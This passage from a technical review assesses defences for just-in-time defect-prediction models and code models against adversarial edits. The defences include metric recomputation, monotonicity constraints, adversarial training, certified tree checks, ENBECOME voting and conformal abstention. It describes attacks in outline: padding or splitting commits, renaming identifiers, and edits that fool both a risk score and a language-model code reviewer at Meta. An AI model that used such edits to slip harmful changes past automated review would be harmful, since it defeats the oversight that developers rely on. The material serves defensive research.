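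RADAR is much more cautious than the second team because it requires more than a low score. It has merged about 332,000 changes. The changes it reviewed cause production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, and developers revert them a third as often. Much of this difference may arise because RADAR selects changes that were already safe. The results also come from normal use, so they do not show how well the system would resist someone trying to get a harmful change through.

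The other checks offer some protection against an attack on the risk score. Padding or splitting a change might lower the score, but the language model that reviews the code could still detect the bug. That protection is weaker if the same edit fools both models, which is possible because both take the code as input. One organisation within Meta has relaxed the score threshold for bot changes so far that it effectively relies on the language model's review alone. Approved bot changes still wait for a set period before they merge, and a person can reject them during that time.

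## How can robustness be improved and measured?

The simplest defence against an attacker who overwrites a commit's metrics is for the prediction service to recompute them itself just before it queries the model. This defeats every feature-space attack, provided nobody has tampered with the metrics script or the repository. It does not stop a developer who pads, splits or rewords a commit, because those edits change the true metrics. Most other defences try to make the model less sensitive to such edits. The evidence for these defences comes largely from credit, phishing and network data, or from whole functions, though the work on calibration and abstention uses commits.

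### Rejecting impossible rows

A team that has to accept metrics from another system can at least check them. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a review of the field, sorts such checks into three types. For commits, the checks would cover which metrics an attacker can change (ndev cannot be changed when committing), which values a column allows (fix is 0 or 1), and how columns relate (nd cannot exceed nf). Only 13 of the reviewed studies address all three.

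The rules need to be written carefully. Khan and colleagues told language models to follow two rules when altering commit data: total churn equals lines added plus lines deleted (la + ld), and an author's experience is at least their recent experience, which is at least their subsystem experience. Under Kamei's definitions, however, recent experience can be lower than subsystem experience. An author who made ten commits two years ago, all to one subsystem, has a subsystem experience of 10 but a recent experience of 10/3, or about 3.3. A filter with that rule would reject a real commit, so a team should first test its rules on the project's past commits.

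Filters also stop only attackers who don't account for them. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) applies the HopSkipJump attack to network traffic data, where one group of columns records a connection's state and should sum to 1. The ordinary attack produced values as high as 247,739. A version that followed the rules produced valid rows and took little extra time.

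### Limiting the effect of one metric

The invented logistic regression adds 0.01 to z for every added line, so going from 25 lines to 8,402 adds about 84. If the model used 0.3 × ln(la + 1) instead, the same jump would add only 1.7, which would still push a commit with a z of −0.8 over the boundary. The log would also make the model more sensitive to tiny commits, because going from one line to three would add 0.21 instead of 0.02.

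Clipping treats every value above a cap as equal to the cap. With a cap of 500 lines, the jump from 25 to 8,402 lines adds 4.75 to the original model's z. A rank transform replaces each value with its percentile, on a scale from 0 to 1, so no metric can add more than its weight to z.

Log and rank transforms have almost no effect on decision trees, because they keep commits in the same order. A split at 100 lines becomes a split at ln(100 + 1). Clipping affects a tree only if the tree has splits above the cap.

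The closest evidence from defect data on whether normalisation helps is discouraging. Awal and colleagues normalised the PostgreSQL metrics as Kamei and colleagues had, and their attack had its highest success rate on that data. They did not attack the same models without normalisation, so it may still have helped a little.

A monotonicity constraint prevents the score from falling when a chosen metric rises. In logistic regression, the constraint rules out a negative weight for that metric. In boosted trees, the training algorithm can reject any split that would violate the constraint. Without a constraint, a regression might give nf a weight of 0.5 and nd a weight of −0.2 because the two metrics usually rise together. A developer could then lower the score by moving an edited file to another directory.

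If a model is constrained so that its risk score never falls as lines added (la) increases, nobody can hide a bug by padding a commit. Padding can still cause a false alarm, and splitting a commit still lowers the score. The constraint may reduce accuracy only slightly, since *TraceJIT* (Morita, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2024) notes that most of the predictive power of just-in-time (JIT) models comes from larger changes being riskier. The constraint suits size metrics better than metrics such as age, which may be linked to higher risk in some projects and lower risk in others.

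### Training on altered rows

In adversarial training, an algorithm alters some training rows at each step to make the current model misclassify them, then adds them to the training data with their original labels.

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *TabularBench*, tested this on more than 200 neural networks and five datasets, none of them about software defects. Their attack combines a gradient method with a genetic search and has to obey each dataset's rules. If it produces an invalid row, they count the attack as failed. These are the results for five types of network on credit data:

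| Network | Standard training, no attack | Standard training, attacked | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 7.9% | 73.9% | 70.3% |
| RLN | 68.3% | 0.0% | 69.5% | 63.0% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 2.4% | 65.5% | 10.4% |
| STG | 66.4% | 53.6% | 15.6% | 12.1% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With standard training, the networks were almost equally accurate when not under attack, so ordinary test scores could not be used to predict which would stay accurate under attack. Adversarial training greatly helped TabTransformer and RLN but badly harmed STG and TabNet. Simonetto and colleagues write that it improved accuracy under attack in all cases, but their own figures contradict this.

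The figures are also easy to misread because the attack targets only one class, here the loans to refuse. An accuracy of 0.0% suggests that the scores without an attack cover only that class too. If so, a network that refused every loan would score 100% in every column. On the phishing data, TabNet after adversarial training scored 91.8% under attack and 99.5% without an attack, so it may have been flagging almost everything.

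The test closest to software development is in Montaruli's (2025) thesis, *Adversarial challenges and defenses in ml-driven cybersecurity systems*, which evaluates adversarial training for detectors of phishing pages and malicious software packages and reports both benefits and limitations.

Adversarial training can also mislead the model because it assumes that a commit's label stays correct after the commit is altered. If the algorithm raises la (lines added) from 25 to 8,402 and keeps the label "clean", it teaches the model that enormous commits are as safe as small ones. A safer version would use only edits that don't change the program's behaviour, such as added comments or verified refactoring, and would recompute the metrics from the edited commit.

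### Proving that a tree cannot be fooled

A failed attack is weak evidence of robustness, but a decision tree's structure allows an exact check. For example, a hypothetical tree with two splits on lines added might predict "clean" up to 60 lines, "buggy" from 61 to 200, and "clean" again above 200, perhaps because the largest commits in the training data only imported libraries. For a commit that adds 40 lines, the check lists the leaves it could reach if padded with extra lines.

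| Leaf | Prediction | Up to 15 extra lines | Up to 8,377 extra lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| la ≤ 60 | Clean | 40–55 | 40–60 |
| 60 < la ≤ 200 | Buggy | None | 61–200 |
| la > 200 | Clean | None | 201–8,417 |

With at most 15 extra lines, the commit can reach only a clean leaf, which proves that no such padding changes the prediction. With the larger allowance, 21 extra lines are enough to reach the buggy leaf. The explanation-guided attack would overshoot to 8,417 lines and fail. A monotonicity constraint on la would have ruled this tree out, because the tree's predicted risk decreases above 200 lines.

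The same idea works for a forest. Suppose it has 100 trees with seven splits each, on six metrics. If only one metric changes, the score can change only where that metric crosses one of its thresholds, so testing one value in each interval between or beyond its thresholds covers every possibility. The forest has at most 700 thresholds, so checking every possible change to any single metric takes at most 706 predictions per commit. This would give the exact share of correct predictions that a one-metric change can reverse, whereas the attack success rate (ASR) gives only a lower bound.

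The number of predictions needed grows quickly with the number of metrics checked together. If the thresholds are evenly divided among the six metrics, checking every pair takes about 209,000 predictions, and checking all six together takes about 2.7 trillion. Larger checks therefore need a solver that can rule out many combinations at once.

Robust tree training chooses splits by counting the mistakes they could make under attack. Suppose an attacker can change the number of lines added (la) by up to 20 and the number of files modified (nf) by one. A split at 50 lines misclassifies 5 of 100 training commits, but another 25 are close enough for the attacker to push across. A split at three files misclassifies 10, and the attacker can push 4 more across. Ordinary training chooses the split on lines because it makes fewer mistakes without an attack, while robust training chooses the split on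 files because its worst case is 14 mistakes instead of 30.

These checks are calculated the same way for commits as for any other tabular data. The loss of accuracy from robust training would depend on the data, so a team would have to measure it on its own commits.

### Voting over renamed copies

Models that take code as input need other defences. Han, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models*, propose ENBECOME, which needs no retraining and no access to the model's internals. It has four steps:

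1. Make 100 copies of the function.
2. In each copy, choose 90% of the identifiers (names that the programmer picked) at random, and insert, replace or delete characters in them. Change every occurrence of a name in the same way.
3. Have the model classify each copy.
4. Return the majority answer.

The method relies on adversarial names being fragile. An attacker searches for the particular name that fools the model, and a few random edits usually spoil it. Han and colleagues tested this on 1,000 samples from a defect-detection dataset, using a renaming attack called ALERT:

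| Copies | Accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 47.0% |
| 100 | 62.9% | 8.8% |
| 1,000 | 63.3% | 8.9% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 8.9% |

A hundred copies removed most of the successful attacks for 1.4 points of accuracy, and more copies brought no further gain.

In a larger comparison with three attacks on CodeBERT, ENBECOME lowered the average attack success rate from 42.4% to 9.7%. Two defences that retrain the model, RoPGen and SPACE, lowered it only to 21.8% and 27.3%, although their accuracy was one to two points higher than ENBECOME's. According to the paper's abstract, ENBECOME reduced accuracy by 0.29% in this comparison, but the results show a rise of that size, from 61.86% to 62.15%.

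ENBECOME also helped two larger models, StarCoder and CodeLlama, whose attack success rates fell from 87% and 69% to about 30%. Their accuracy was at most 50% before the attack, so there was little accuracy to preserve. Voting takes 0.72 seconds per function, compared with about 0.01 for the retrained models, but ENBECOME needs 22 minutes of preparation, compared with 39 hours for RoPGen.

These results may overstate how well the method works. Simonetto and colleagues warn that defences other than adversarial training have failed once attackers knew about them and adapted. Han and colleagues tested the method with existing attacks and do not describe one that searches for names that still affect the prediction after random edits.

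### What the guarantee covers

ENBECOME also reports how many identifiers an attacker could rename without changing the vote. Let h be the number of identifiers, k the number that each copy keeps, and r the number that the attacker renames. The chance that a copy keeps at least one renamed identifier is

β = 1 − C(h − r, k) / C(h, k),

where C(h, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from h. If a copy keeps none of them, the proof assumes that it looks the same whether or not the attack took place. Only a share β of the copies can then change their answer. The method certifies r renamings if

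p_low − β · p_high > 0.5,

where p_low and p_high are statistical bounds on the share of copies that give the winning answer.

Suppose a function has seven identifiers, each copy keeps two, and the bounds are 0.95 and 1. If one identifier is renamed, β = 1 − 15/21 ≈ 0.29 and 0.95 − 0.29 = 0.66, so the vote is safe. If two are renamed, β = 1 − 10/21 ≈ 0.52 and 0.95 − 0.52 = 0.43, so the vote is not safe. The certified radius is therefore 1. In the defect-detection experiments, the average radius was 1.63 out of an average of 6.55 identifiers.

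The proof does not quite fit the method. It assumes that the identifiers a copy does not keep are masked, which would remove every trace of the attacker's choice, but ENBECOME only edits their characters. If the attacker renames "count" to "qty", the copies might contain "coQunt" without the attack and "qtyZ" with it, and the model can still classify the two differently. The theorem would apply if the method replaced the names with a fixed placeholder. For the method as described, the low ASR is supported by experiment but not by the proof.

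Even a sound version would cover only renaming, not dead code, reordered statements or a reworded commit message. It would guarantee only that the model's prediction stays the same, even if that prediction is wrong.

Replacing every variable name with a standard label, such as VAR1 or VAR2, would make the prediction immune to renamed variables, but the model would lose whatever it had learned from meaningful names.

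ENBECOME had little effect on accuracy, but Hort and colleagues lost about 12 points with VulBERTa when they combined predictions over transformed code. With PLBART, combining predictions gave 59.2% even when the weights were tuned on separate validation data, below the 61.8% for the untouched functions. Each function had only about six transformed versions on average, mostly with changes to whitespace, comments or dead code. Voting cancels errors that differ between versions, but if dead code pushes most versions towards the same wrong answer, voting makes that answer more likely to win. The two studies used different models and edits, so comparing them doesn't show why their results differed. Neither gives a reason to expect voting to make a detector more accurate.

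### Letting the model abstain

A person could also review the commits whose predictions are uncertain. That requires confidence scores that match how often the model is right, and *On the calibration of Just-in-time Defect Prediction* (2025) reports calibration errors of 2% to 35% for JIT models. Researchers calculate this error by grouping predictions with similar scores and comparing each group's average score with the share of its predictions that are correct. If a model's average confidence in one group is 70% but only 45% of those predictions are correct, the gap is 25 points.

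Platt scaling fits a curve to convert a model's raw scores into realistic probabilities. It improved the calibration of DeepJIT but pushed the scores of defective commits below 0.5, so a team that kept the usual threshold would stop catching them. The curve normally preserves how commits are ranked, so it does not protect against an attack that changes the ranking.

Conformal prediction replaces a single label with a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025), in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, give the standard recipe. For each commit in a held-out set, record the probability s(x, y) that the model gave to the true label. Choose a cut-off q that all but the lowest of these scores reach. With 99 held-out commits and a target of 95%, q is the fifth-lowest score. For a new commit, the set is

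C(x) = {y : s(x, y) ≥ q}.

Suppose the cut-off q is 0.12. A commit with a buggy score of 0.08 gets the set {clean}, because its clean score of 0.92 is above the cut-off and its buggy score is below it. A commit with a buggy score of 0.31 gets {clean, buggy}, so the model in effect abstains.

Shahini, Metzger and Pohl (2024), in *An Empirical Study on Just-in-time Conformal Defect Prediction*, applied conformal prediction to DeepJIT and CC2Vec on the Qt and OpenStack data. It could ensure correctness with 95% probability for only 27% of DeepJIT's predictions and 9% of CC2Vec's. It also filtered out up to 86% of DeepJIT's missed bugs and 83% of its false alarms. For CC2Vec, it filtered out up to 100% of missed bugs and 90% of false alarms. These filtering rates partly reflect how many predictions the method withholds. If it withholds 91% of CC2Vec's predictions, a random filter of the same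 size would also remove about 91% of the mistakes.

The guarantee is also an average over all commits, so answering {clean} for every Mozilla commit would meet a 95% target while missing every bug. A team that cares about missed bugs should set a separate cut-off for each class.

Deliberate manipulation breaks the guarantee. The proof requires new commits to be exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning roughly that both come from the same process in no particular order. An attacker violates this condition by choosing commits that the model misjudges. If they lower a buggy commit's score from 40% to 8%, the set shrinks from {clean, buggy} to {clean}, so the model confidently gives the wrong label.

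Robust versions of conformal prediction allow for the worst change within a fixed limit. If permitted edits can move a score by at most 35 percentage points, the method treats the 8% score for "buggy" as a possible 43% and keeps "buggy" in the set. For images, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski reduce the number of random samples needed per input from around 10,000 to about 150. In *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, Qian and Xing (2025) instead attack the held-out data too, and find that a suitable attack strength keeps coverage near its target for a range of later attacks.

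Either approach would make a JIT model abstain more often, when so few of its predictions can be shown to be reliable already. Abstaining helps only if a reviewer then checks the commit. If the commit merges automatically, an attacker can get it through just by making the model abstain.

### A sound test of robustness

A robustness test should use several attacks and count the model as failing on a commit if any of them reverses its correct prediction. If one attack reverses 40 of 100 correct predictions and another reverses 30, including 10 of the same ones, the model has failed on 60. At least one attack should be designed to defeat the defence in use. Researchers should use separate validation data to choose settings such as the number of metrics to alter.

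Robustness tests should count only feasible changes to the input. *FraudBench* (2026), a robustness benchmark for financial models, treats a perturbation that breaks the data's rules as an invalid record. Feasibility matters even if the aim is only to rank models, because Simonetto and colleagues found no relation, under standard training, between a network's robustness to unconstrained attacks and its robustness to attacks that had to follow the rules.

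Researchers should report the size of each change in percentiles and give success rates for several limits, such as 5, 10 and 25 percentile points, because a single limit can mislead. On the phishing data, TabNet with adversarial training alone fell to 0% under the largest perturbations tested, while a version also trained on synthetic data stayed above 40%.

Missed bugs and false alarms need separate rates.

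The training data should come before the test data. Bludau and Pretschner argue in *Rethinking Effort Awareness* that evaluations of reviewing effort that ignore the order of events overstate how well JIT models perform. Sorting commits by date is not enough because labels arrive late, as Song, Minku and Yao (2023) point out in *On the validity of retrospective predictive performance evaluation procedures*. In practice, a team waits a while, then treats a commit as clean if nobody has found a bug. In Qt, the median bug took 526 days to fix, so with a 90-day wait, more than half of the buggy commits would enter the training data as clean. For a realistic test, the model has to be trained on the labels that were available at the time of prediction.

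Finally, some tests should require the prediction to change. Researchers could pair each bug-introducing commit with the commit that reverted it, and count a pair as correct only if the model labels the first buggy and the second clean. A model that always predicts "clean" would score zero, and one that guesses at random would score at most 25% on average.

Neither the attack study nor TabularBench meets all of these conditions:

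| Condition | Awal and colleagues | Simonetto and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Several attacks | Five, reported separately | Two, combined |
| Feasible changes only | Discard negative values | Enforce each dataset's rules |
| Size of change | Number of metrics altered | Straight-line distance |
| Missed bugs and false alarms apart | Combined | One class attacked |
| Tests where the answer should change | None | None |

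TabularBench also covers only neural networks, while most of the metric-based defect predictors under attack are trees or regressions. It splits its credit data randomly instead of by date. But its framework would suit commit data well. Simonetto and colleagues looked for public, real-world datasets with two classes and known relationships between features, and found only five. Kamei's commit data appears to meet the same criteria, with rules such as nd ≤ nf that follow from the features' definitions. The benchmark's maintainers invite new datasets.
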